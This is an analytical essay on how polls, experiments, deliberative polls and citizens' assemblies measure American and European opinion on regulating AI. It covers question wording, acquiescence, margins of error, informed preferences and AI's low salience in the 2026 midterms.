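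The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates the result by claiming that a local data centre gets majority support once it has guardrails. When the alternative was a ban on local data centres, the regulated data centre led with 47%, which is not a majority. It won 73% to 6% against an unregulated one, but both options allowed the data centre, so people who wanted neither could only answer "not sure" or choose the less bad one.

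A question that offers no alternative gives an even higher figure. In September 2026, 72% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. Part of the difference from the institute's 57% and 38% may come from the date and the population, since Quinnipiac interviewed all adults after the attack on Hugging Face. A campaigner could still accurately quote any of the three figures.

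### The answers on offer

Leaving out a "not sure" option raises the percentages for both sides, and the more popular side usually gains more. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests, 13% opposed it and 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises support to 71 ÷ (71 + 13), or about 85%. That is close to the 89% who supported independent review in the Verasight survey, which had no "not sure" option. Most of the gap between 71% and 89% may therefore come from the answer options. The comparison is approximate because the two proposals differ and only the institute's was presented with an objection.

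Excluding unsure respondents also assumes that they would have split the same way as everyone else. Support would have stayed at 71% if they had all opposed the bill and risen to 87% if they had all supported it.

Verasight asked adults about the regulations that AI companies propose for their own industry, and let them answer that they were not sure or did not know enough. A third (33%) chose that answer, while 43% said the regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, 15% said they served the companies and the public equally, and 9% said they mainly protected the public. Excluding the unsure group would raise the 43% to 64%. On a topic this unfamiliar, "don't know" answers are part of the finding, and if a question doesn't allow them, some people will make up an opinion on the spot.

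The wording of a middle option matters too. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In the institute's survey two weeks earlier, 56% were concerned, 18% were excited, 19% were "totally neutral" and 6% were not sure. The share who were mainly concerned was nearly the same, but the ratio of concerned to excited respondents was almost six to one in Pew's survey and three to one in the institute's.

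The middle options probably explain much of this. Someone who uses AI every day and worries about it can choose "equally concerned and excited", but is hardly "totally neutral". In the institute's survey, such a person may have chosen "somewhat excited", the answer that accounted for 13 of its 18 points. The institute also asked about the growth of AI and its risks, not its use in daily life, and surveyed only likely voters.

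Repeating one question over time avoids most of these problems. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. This is much better evidence that opinion changed and then levelled off than any comparison between pollsters.

Respondents can also look more one-sided when they may choose only one answer. When the institute made voters choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. Gallup's 2025 survey evidently let people name more than one rule-maker, because the answers add up to more than 100%. In that survey, 54% said the government should create rules, 53% said companies should work together on a shared set, and 16% wanted each company to make its own. The questions also differ in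 substance, since the institute's company-led option had companies judging their own compliance. But anyone who saw only the forced choice would probably underestimate how many people want companies to help write the rules.

### Agreeing with a statement

In a 2023 survey of Americans and Europeans, listed by AI Impacts, 91% agreed that AI "requires careful management" and 3% disagreed. Some of this agreement is probably acquiescence. People may agree to be polite or to finish quickly, and someone with no opinion can easily think of a reason to agree when the question gives only one side.

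Researchers can detect acquiescence with a split sample. They show a statement to a random half of respondents and ask the other half to choose between that statement and its opposite. Because the halves are random, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the format. The method needs many respondents, though. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference is about six points before adjusting for weighting, so a small effect would go unnoticed.

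The other method is to reverse the statement. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) did this in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a survey of 1,099 American adults for the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed when "support" was replaced with "oppose". These figures add up to 108%, but the total could not have exceeded 100% if everyone had answered consistently.

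Suppose that some respondents, the yes-sayers, agree with both statements and that everyone else answers consistently. Supporters and yes-sayers make up 71%, and opponents and yes-sayers make up 37%. The yes-sayers are then 71 + 37 − 100 = 8%, which leaves 63% who really support such regulation and 29% who oppose it. The estimate is rough because the survey counted agreement among people who had an opinion on each statement, and they may not have been the same people both times. Some respondents may also have misread "oppose". Even so, acquiescence inflated support by several points but did not create the majority.

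The AI Policy Institute did not reverse any of its agree-or-disagree statements. If 8% of its respondents were also yes-sayers, agreement with a guaranteed off switch would drop from 86% to 78%, still a very large majority. Another statement, which 84% accepted and 7% rejected, has a worse problem because it combined two claims: that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems, and that Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed. The 84% therefore does not measure how many people believe the risk is serious, because someone who thinks it is small but would like Congress to look into it has no accurate answer, and neither does someone who thinks it is serious but distrusts Congress.

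### Too fast, or in need of slowing down?

Two survey questions from 2023 seem to give very different results on what Americans thought about the pace of AI. According to the Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* (2023), 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2% said it was too slow, and 19% were not sure. The AI Policy Institute asked that year whether people would prefer to slow AI development down or speed it up, and 72% chose slower and 8% faster.

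One survey let people say the pace was fine, but the other made them pick a direction or say they were not sure. Many people who thought the pace was fine probably chose slowing down, which may have seemed the safer answer. People can also favour slowing down as a precaution against something that has not happened yet, without thinking the current pace is too fast.

In both results, very few people wanted AI to move faster. The results differ on whether a majority was unhappy with the current pace, and the question that allowed people to be satisfied is the better evidence on that point. The 49% is also hard to compare with the 71% from the same survey who supported regulation that slows AI, because the 71% excludes people with no opinion. Excluding unsure respondents from the pace question raises the 49% to 60%. The remaining 11-point gap may reflect acquiescence or the difference between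 the questions.

*Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (Short and Casper, 2025), a small survey of 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York, found still lower support for slowing the overall pace of AI development, at 38%. This was the least popular of 18 proposals for regulating AI and the only one without majority support. Labelling AI-generated content was the most popular kind of measure, with average support of 91%. Respondents may have thought a general slowdown unnecessary because the list also offered 17 more specific ways of dealing with AI's problems.

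The difference could also come from the sample. All three states lean Democratic, the survey left out people without jobs, and a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about ±5.7 points. Short and Casper also report that 75% of all responses were supportive. That percentage covers as many as 5,400 answers (300 people times 18 proposals), but it is less precise than a survey of 5,400 people would be, because one person who likes regulation can contribute 18 supportive answers.

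### What the margin of error covers

Readers can calculate a poll's design effect from its reported margin of error when the pollster does not publish one. For the 1,007 people in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, the formula that ignores weighting gives ±3.09 points, but the institute reports ±4.2. The design effect is therefore (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. Dividing 1,007 by 1.85 gives an effective sample of about 540, the size of a simple random sample with the same precision.

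The same calculation works for other polls. The table compares the institute's survey with three others: one reported in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), and the 2023 survey with the reversed statements.

| Survey | Respondents | Margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 (calculated) | 540 |
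| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | ±4.7 | 2.3 (calculated) | 435 |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 | ±3.5 | 1.68 (reported) | 790 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | 1,099 | about ±3 | 1.02 (reported) | 1,082 |

The Future of Life Institute's poll had nearly as many respondents as the AI Policy Institute's, but it is less precise because its responses had to be weighted more unevenly to match the population. Both pollsters also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which makes the weights more uneven but is reasonable if those people were answering carelessly.

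A sample with a low design effect can still represent the population poorly. The 2023 survey has the lowest design effect in the table because its respondents already matched the population closely on age, sex, income and the other traits used for weighting. But they came from online panels, so Annenberg's probability sample may represent the population better despite its higher design effect.

The margin also omits any error that affects all respondents in the same direction. If people who join online panels are five points more favourable to regulation than other people, a poll of 100,000 of them will still be five points out. A larger sample also won't fix a slanted question, a missing "not sure" option or a bad guess about who is likely to vote. These errors can be much larger than the margin. Changing the alternative moved support for the ban by 42 points, ten times the institute's margin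 of ±4.2.

### Questions that mention a cost

In *AI Governance*, a report on its own polling about AI, Fathom argues that people agree to almost anything desirable when they don't have to give up something else for it. Standard opinion surveys therefore find near-universal support for child safety or accountability, which does little to help anyone write a policy. Fathom instead asks people what they would give up.

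Both answer options in Gallup's 2025 survey named a drawback. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules. The other 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% supported keeping the rules, compared with 79% of both Republicans and independents.

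This is strong evidence that most Americans would generally put safety rules ahead of speed. It is weaker evidence about any particular rule, because pollsters did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and "more slowly" could mean a delay of a month or of ten years. The word "maintain" may also have raised support, because it suggests that the rules already exist and that dropping them would be a loss. In fact, the United States had few federal rules written specifically for AI.

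In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both the rules and the lead. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 results, 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so at least half held both views. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how these respondents would rank the two. Separate questions about importance can't produce a ranking, because a person can call any number of things important. The pollster would have to ask whether people would keep a safety rule if it meant that China took the lead.

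CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same tension in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from mid-September. Most respondents thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but they also wanted to slow development down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. These views are compatible if people think America is far enough ahead to slow down, or that China would slow down too. Many respondents may also not have considered them together.

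The CBS poll suggests that most of the nearly eight in ten Quinnipiac respondents who favoured slowing or stopping AI development only want to slow it down. The Quinnipiac figure alone could include a large group who want to stop it.

### An experiment with competing features

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to measure what people would trade off without asking them directly. In this kind of experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. From many choices, researchers can work out how much each feature raises the chance that people will choose a package.

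In December 2025, 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety from AI harms or technological innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks.

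Proposals that aimed at safety instead of innovation were about 12 points more likely to be chosen, at roughly 56% versus 44%. Having governments instead of firms write the rules added about three points, as did making the rules international instead of national. Safety therefore had by far the largest effect of the three features, but the gap is much smaller than in Gallup's survey, where respondents preferred rules to speed by 71 points.

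Part of the explanation is mathematical. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each had seven possible opponents, three of which had the same aim. When both proposals in a pair had the same aim, one won and one lost however much the respondent cared about safety, so these pairs added nothing to the gap. The whole 12.5-point gap comes from the other four-sevenths of the pairs, where it must be 12.5 ÷ (4/7), or about 22 points. In those pairs, safety proposals beat innovation proposals by about 61% to 39%.

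That is still much closer than Gallup's result, probably because the innovation option was more attractive. Choosing speed in Gallup's question meant accepting fewer safety rules, whereas the experiment's proposals to promote innovation were still forms of regulation and did not mention any loss of safety. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which means many were choosing between two things they liked.

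The choice of countries also reduced the gap. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. An American survey such as Gallup's would therefore show a larger lead even with the same questions. Respondents also had no "not sure" option, and people who pick at random pull both sides towards 50%. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but this seems to have mattered little, because results were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

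The 61% is also not the share of people who prefer safety to innovation, because conjoint results mix how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Suppose 40% of respondents always choose the safety proposal. The other 60% prefer innovation but care more about who writes the rules and where they apply, so innovation decides their choice only when both of those features are the same, which happens in a quarter of the pairs where the aims differ. In the other three quarters, they choose the safety proposal half the time, so they choose it in 37.5% of all these pairs. Respondents as a whole then choose safety 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 62.5% of the time, although most of them prefer innovation. Gallup's result makes such a split very unlikely in the United States, but the experiment alone can't rule it out.

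Gallup's 80% is therefore the more direct evidence of how many Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety rules. The experiment is more useful for designing a rule, because it suggests that people care much more about what the rule is for than about who writes it.

The alternatives a question offers can also affect how much support international rules appear to have. In June 2026, 55% of likely voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, and 26% opposed it. American respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's study had no clear preference between national and international regulation. Someone can support cooperation when the alternative is no cooperation and still be just as happy with a good national law.

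Lundgren and Tallberg also measured two order effects that most polls don't measure. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so coming first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by nearly 12 points, almost as much as aiming at safety did. The preference for government over firms was also four points stronger for the second topic respondents saw than for the first, a difference larger than the average preference itself. Neither effect biases the main results, because the researchers randomised which features appeared first and the order of the topics.

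A poll that always shows its options in the same order lacks this protection. The AI Policy Institute labels its options A and B in the six choices about bans, standards and data centres, and option A lost every time. If respondents saw the options in that order, a tendency to pick the first one would have reduced the winning margins.

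## What people know, and what they choose after hearing both sides

When a voter tells a pollster that AI companies should have to test their models, her answer may be a non-attitude, which she might reverse next week. If she really leans that way but has never heard the case against required testing, her answer is a first reaction. An informed preference is what she chooses after learning what the proposal would do and hearing the best arguments on each side. It may match her first reaction, and it may still be a mistake, but an opposing campaign is less likely to change her mind because she has already heard the main objections.

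### Who has heard of the AI companies

Fewer than half of American registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March 2026. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey of the California Institute of Technology showed 2,187 voters from YouGov's online panel a list of companies and asked which ones they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026). At least 92% had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, but only 74% had heard of OpenAI, 54% of the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% of Anthropic, 42% of DeepSeek and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, an invented company on the list, which suggests that few people were ticking names at random.

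People can have heard of a company while knowing very little about it, and the researchers did not ask what they knew. On the other hand, someone may use ChatGPT every day without knowing that OpenAI makes it.

This ignorance matters more for some questions than for others. People can want drug trials without being able to name a drug company, and the same goes for tests of AI models. But they need to know something about Anthropic to judge whether to trust it over the government, and most adults in a June Verasight poll said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute between the two to have an opinion.

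Awareness of Anthropic was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with a high-school education or less, and 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Young voters knew the AI companies better than older voters did, by 29 points for DeepSeek. If people supported regulation mainly because they knew little about the industry, better-informed groups should support it less. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, young voters did support it less, but Democrats backed mandatory tests as much as Republicans did.

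### Ten arguments and a verdict

The Program for Public Consultation designed its 2025 survey to measure informed preferences. Respondents first read a briefing on what AI programs can do, their benefits (such as earlier detection of tumours) and their harms (such as biased decisions and stolen data). They also read that some experts fear AI could become uncontrollable and that others think this fear is exaggerated. Overall, 69% said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI, compared with 53% of independents.

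Respondents then read that the government can either act after a product has harmed people or try to prevent the harm. They next read a proposal to keep programs that decide on matters such as loans and hiring out of general use until they pass a test, followed by alternating arguments for and against it. The table pairs the arguments in the order they appeared and gives in brackets the share who found each one "very" convincing.

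| Argument for testing | Convincing | Argument against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% (39%) | Too much caution will hurt innovation and raise prices | 60% (20%) |
| Companies cut corners on safety to beat competitors | 84% (40%) | Industry can address risks faster than government | 64% (22%) |
| A faulty program wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud | 84% (47%) | Companies are already liable for harm under existing laws | 62% (20%) |
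| Health insurers used AI to reject as many claims as possible | 82% (45%) | Companies that harm customers lose them, so the market will solve this | 59% (19%) |
| Many programs treat minorities, older people and women worse | 77% (33%) | Officials could build their own bias into the tests | 69% (25%) |

At least 43% of people found both sides convincing, since 83% accepted the opening argument and 60% accepted the reply. Republicans found every argument against testing more convincing than Democrats did.

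Finally, respondents reread the proposal, rated it from 0 to 10 and chose whether to favour or oppose it. Overall, 79% favoured it and 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Only 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured it while considering it tolerable at best.

Sixty percent of respondents found the argument about innovation convincing and 79% favoured the proposal, so at least 39% (60 + 79 − 100) did both, or about two-thirds of those who found the argument convincing. But respondents did not learn how much innovation might be lost. Someone who accepts "some" lost innovation might not accept a two-year wait for a better cancer test.

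The results by age and education make it harder to dismiss support for testing as ignorance. The proposal was favoured by 93% of people with a postgraduate degree and 75% of those with a high-school education or less. Support was 84% among adults under 35 and 80% among those 65 and over, whereas the AI Policy Institute found that support for its bill on mandatory safety tests was 37 points lower among younger voters than older ones. The briefing may have won over younger people, but other differences between the surveys could also explain the contrast. The Maryland proposal covers decisions on jobs and loans, which young adults are likely to face soon, and its final question had no "not sure" option, which 22% of younger voters chose in the institute's survey.

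### Support with and without a briefing

The Maryland researchers asked for a verdict only after presenting the arguments, so their survey cannot show whether anybody changed their mind. Comparing it with their other surveys gives some indication. They ran a similar survey in March 2024, and the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the results. In February 2026 they put short versions of several proposals to 2,509 other adults, without a briefing or opposing arguments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026) gives the wording, and Voice of the People published the results.

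| Proposal | March 2024, with briefing | July–August 2025, with briefing | February 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test programs that make important decisions before use | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Let the government audit such programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Label AI-generated fake images and videos | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban such fakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
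| Seek a treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Support for testing hardly differed between people who had read five objections and people who had read none. This suggests that first reactions to this proposal are a fairly good guide to informed preferences. However, different people answered each time, and the arguments for testing may have offset the arguments against it. The AI Policy Institute's arguments also had only a small effect on support for cybersecurity standards in January 2025.

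The labelling rule did worst after a briefing, perhaps because respondents had read objections about free speech. The treaty also had less support in 2025 than in 2026, but the 2025 version would have let a United Nations agency inspect member countries' weapons, which the short 2026 question did not mention. Details like this may affect support more than arguments do. In a question about rules for AI companies, the equivalent details would be who runs a test, how long it takes and what happens to a model that fails.

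The 2026 surveys are less useful for measuring how much Americans agree in general. The organisers report that majorities of both parties support 106 policies nationally, but the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that they chose the questions because earlier surveys of briefed respondents had found bipartisan support.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

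A deliberative poll lets people ask questions and hear how a rule would affect somebody else, which they cannot do when they read arguments on their own. The organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

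Participants also follow the news between the two surveys, so not all of the change in their views comes from the discussion. A control group separates the two effects. If support rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% among similar people who stayed at home, the discussion probably accounts for six of the ten points.

In October 2025, Stanford ran a deliberative poll with control groups on Colorado's AI law, which covers much the same kind of decision-making program as the Maryland survey. The Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls across the United States, plus 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. With groups of this size, a gap between participants and controls of up to about nine points nationally, or 18 in Colorado, could be due to chance. Tracking each person's change is more precise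 than comparing groups, but Colorado's legislators should still not draw strong conclusions from small differences among 52 people.

Learning more about AI can also increase support for it. In an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues, which also had a control group, participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about concrete uses (Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises the study). This fits with the Maryland results, since someone can welcome AI in hospitals and still want it tested first.

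Deliberation can also bring the views of people who have and haven't used AI closer together. Meta and Stanford held a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, about 60% of whom had already used ChatGPT. Where users and non-users disagreed beforehand, non-users were generally more cautious. *Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) reports that both groups moved towards each other during deliberation. If the same happens with AI regulation, some of the differences between groups in ordinary polls would shrink once everyone had the same information.

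A citizens' assembly also starts with random selection, but its members usually meet for longer and write joint recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in November 2025 in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers first surveyed 734 people, of whom 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 12% disagreed. The assembly's 40 members then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding, labels for human-made work and support for people changing careers. They also called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

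The assembly gave jobs more prominence than the survey respondents had. Respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing unemployment and supporting workers received 9% of all choices, compared with 36% for privacy and 21% for preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. The assembly made work one of its five main issues. Deliberation may have persuaded members that jobs mattered more, but a list of five issues also has more room for jobs than a choice of two. The comparison does not show how individual members' views changed, because the survey covered 734 people and only 40 of them wrote the proposals.

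### AI agents that deliberate for people

Bringing random citizens together for several days is expensive, and some decisions about AI depend on information that companies and governments will not show them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate in people's place. All eight researchers are affiliated with Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how the public helps to set AI policy.

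In their system, an agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other people's agents. After each round of messages, another AI system revises a draft policy. The researchers first tried this with simulated people, whose agents discussed how to govern swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents had already agreed. This was a poor test of whether the system can resolve disagreements, since people with very different views can accept the same vague statement.

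The researchers therefore gave the agents a harder task, dividing a budget among four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. If someone wants a 40-30-20-10 split and the group settles on 25% for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the two budgets are 80% similar.

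In 5,947 discussions, simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for exact percentages. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more than those based on four other models. Few of these advantages relate to the merits of a person's case. In a real process, people who knew how to instruct an agent, or could pay for a better one, might get more influence over the policy.

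The researchers then tested the system with 746 Americans from an online panel. Each person went through three processes in random order. In one, an agent represented them. In another, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI system, which wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

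Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures. The table shows how much higher each process scored than the single AI, in standard deviations, and the share of the gap that agents closed.

| Measure | Agent | Direct participation | Share of gap closed |
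|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% (calculated) |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% (calculated) |
| Perceived fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Nobody in the experiment deliberated with other humans, so participants had to imagine a discussion among people when asked to compare one with an agent. They split evenly. The study therefore shows that many people would accept being represented by an agent, but not that agents reach the same conclusions as a deliberative poll. The researchers acknowledge that their simple budget task makes changes in group outcomes hard to detect.

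Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after they participated directly and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. No group filled in the budget twice without a process in between, so some of the change may have come from people who made up their first budget on the spot and could not reproduce it.

A more basic problem with using agents to measure informed preferences is that each agent is based on a short interview, held before the person has heard anyone else's arguments. The agent can defend those first reactions very well, but it has to guess how the person would respond to a good objection. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to add to human participation, not replace it. Among participants, 80% were at least moderately worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

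### Who writes the briefing, who stays and what lasts

Whoever writes a briefing can influence the result without including anything false. The Maryland researchers had experts from each side check that their material was accurate and balanced and that it contained the strongest arguments. Even so, three of the five arguments for testing described harm to particular groups of people, such as claimants who lost their homes after a false accusation of fraud, while the arguments against were mostly general claims about markets and government. The two arguments that most people found "very" convincing were those about benefit fraud and health insurance. An opponent of testing could reasonably have asked for the story of a patient who died waiting for officials to approve a program.

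Sponsors can also have a stake. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and other companies, which could benefit if participants became more comfortable with their products. The Swiss assembly recommended long-term research funding after meeting at a university that does AI research. Both facts are reasons to publish the briefing materials and let critics help write them, though neither shows bias. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, written by defenders of deliberative polling, accepts that researchers must keep questioning whether the conditions for discussion are good, and points to experiments that test parts of the process separately.

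Participants may also be responding to each other more than to the arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that support expressed during discussions strongly predicted how a group's opinion would shift, especially when speakers justified their views well. The link was no stronger when speakers made new arguments. This is encouraging if people were recognising good reasons, but some may have just followed confident speakers.

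The people who stay to the end are an unusual group. The Swiss organisers invited 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 completed the survey and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The share with a university education rose from 44% of survey respondents to 49% of volunteers, while the share on the political right fell from 11% to 7%. The organisers chose the final 40 in a weighted draw to correct such imbalances, which brought the university-educated share down to 37.5%. But weighting could not correct for an interest in AI or a willingness to give up two weekends. The Maryland survey took only 20 minutes, but its response rate was 7.9%.

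Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three American cases that people are willing to take part in deliberation and accept its results, but raises concerns about representativeness and accountability. Some defenders of the method reply that media coverage can convey participants' reasons to everyone who did not take part. That could inform the wider public, though readers will not have had a chance to question the experts.

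Some evidence suggests that deliberation has lasting effects. America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters in 2019, and about a year later participants voted differently from a control group. Fishkin's *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* uses another one-year follow-up, around a midterm election, to examine whether deliberation makes people more deliberative voters. The difference in voting shows that the event affected participants, but not that they kept their views on a particular rule.

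Views on AI may also go out of date quickly. People who deliberated in October 2025 had not heard of Claude Mythos or the attack on Hugging Face, and might choose differently now. A standing citizens' assembly on AI could revisit the same questions as the technology changes, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set one up.

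## Whether this support counts in elections and legislation

A voter can hear both sides, decide that AI companies should have to test their models, and still vote for a candidate who opposes testing but promises lower rents. Testing has low salience for this voter. Suppose that 70 of 100 voters favour a testing law and 30 oppose it, but only two supporters and three opponents would switch candidates over it. A candidate who backs the law would then gain two votes and lose three, even though most voters favour it.

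### AI's rank among voters' concerns

In spring 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. Only about 4% chose AI, far fewer than chose nuclear war. The trend since then is uncertain because no pollster appears to have kept using the same question to rank AI against ordinary election issues up to the November 2026 midterms.

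Many more results are available for 2026. Adults polled by Gallup (2026) could name any problem facing the country, and respondents in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey Final Topline* (2026) could name any issue they wanted candidates to discuss. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in contested districts picked Congress's top priority from a list. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites a New York Times/Siena poll on the most important issue in people's vote.

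Other pollsters asked voters to rate each issue separately. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers 16 issues. Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters about 11 issues in October, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. The exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) surveyed people who had voted.

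| Survey | Question | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January–July | Most important problem facing the country | No AI category; computers and technology reached 1% only in April |
| Navigator Research, May | Top priority for Congress | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July | One issue candidates should talk about | 2% (technology or AI) |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in vote for Congress | Under 1% (with data centres) |
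| Pew Research Center, published October | Very important to vote | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| Gallup, October | Importance to vote | 10th of 11 issues (with data centres) |
| CBS News exit poll, November | Major factor in vote | Over half (AI data centres) |

The high figures at the bottom of the table come from questions that let people call any number of issues important. The percentages for Pew's 16 issues add up to 823%, so the average voter called about eight of them "very important". Questions that allowed only one answer are a better guide to what might decide a vote.

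However, open-ended questions can understate an issue because people do not always think of it unprompted. In July, Pew Research Center gave half its sample a short list of issues instead. From the list, 19% chose healthcare, but only 4% named it in the open-ended version. AI was not on the list, and including it might have raised its share above 2%. But Navigator's list included AI, and only 1% of respondents picked it.

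Pew Research Center found that 54% of voters who supported Democratic candidates called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans. Support for required testing differs much less by party. A Republican legislator could therefore find that most of his voters agree with a testing bill but few will notice how he votes on it.

Congressional staff seem to know this. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 6% named AI or data centres.

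### Safety, jobs and data centres

AI has become more visible in politics since 2023, but much of the attention went to data centres. Pew Research Center found that 61% of voters disliked it when political leaders supported building data centres near them, and only 8% liked it. Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked it and 14% liked it.

Fear of uncontrollable AI is probably a minor reason for opposition to data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, a worse quality of life in 15%, distrust of AI or its industry in 13% and higher utility bills in 10%. More people may care about AI's safety than mention it first, since opposition to a local data centre fell in the AI Policy Institute's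 June survey when the alternative included guardrails on its AI.

Job losses are probably another source of concern. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, *How do voters feel about AI?*, 58% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, and 10% expected the opposite. But only 12% of employed voters were extremely concerned about losing their own job, while 29% were not concerned at all. In the autumn 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, about twice as many people saw a high risk of widespread job losses as saw a high risk of extinction.

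A voter who calls AI "very important" could be worried about any of these. No pollster appears to have asked such voters what they meant, so it is unclear how many have safety in mind.

### Which party voters trust on AI

In late September, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times, adults under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and over. In June, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about their concern and excitement and found the opposite age pattern.

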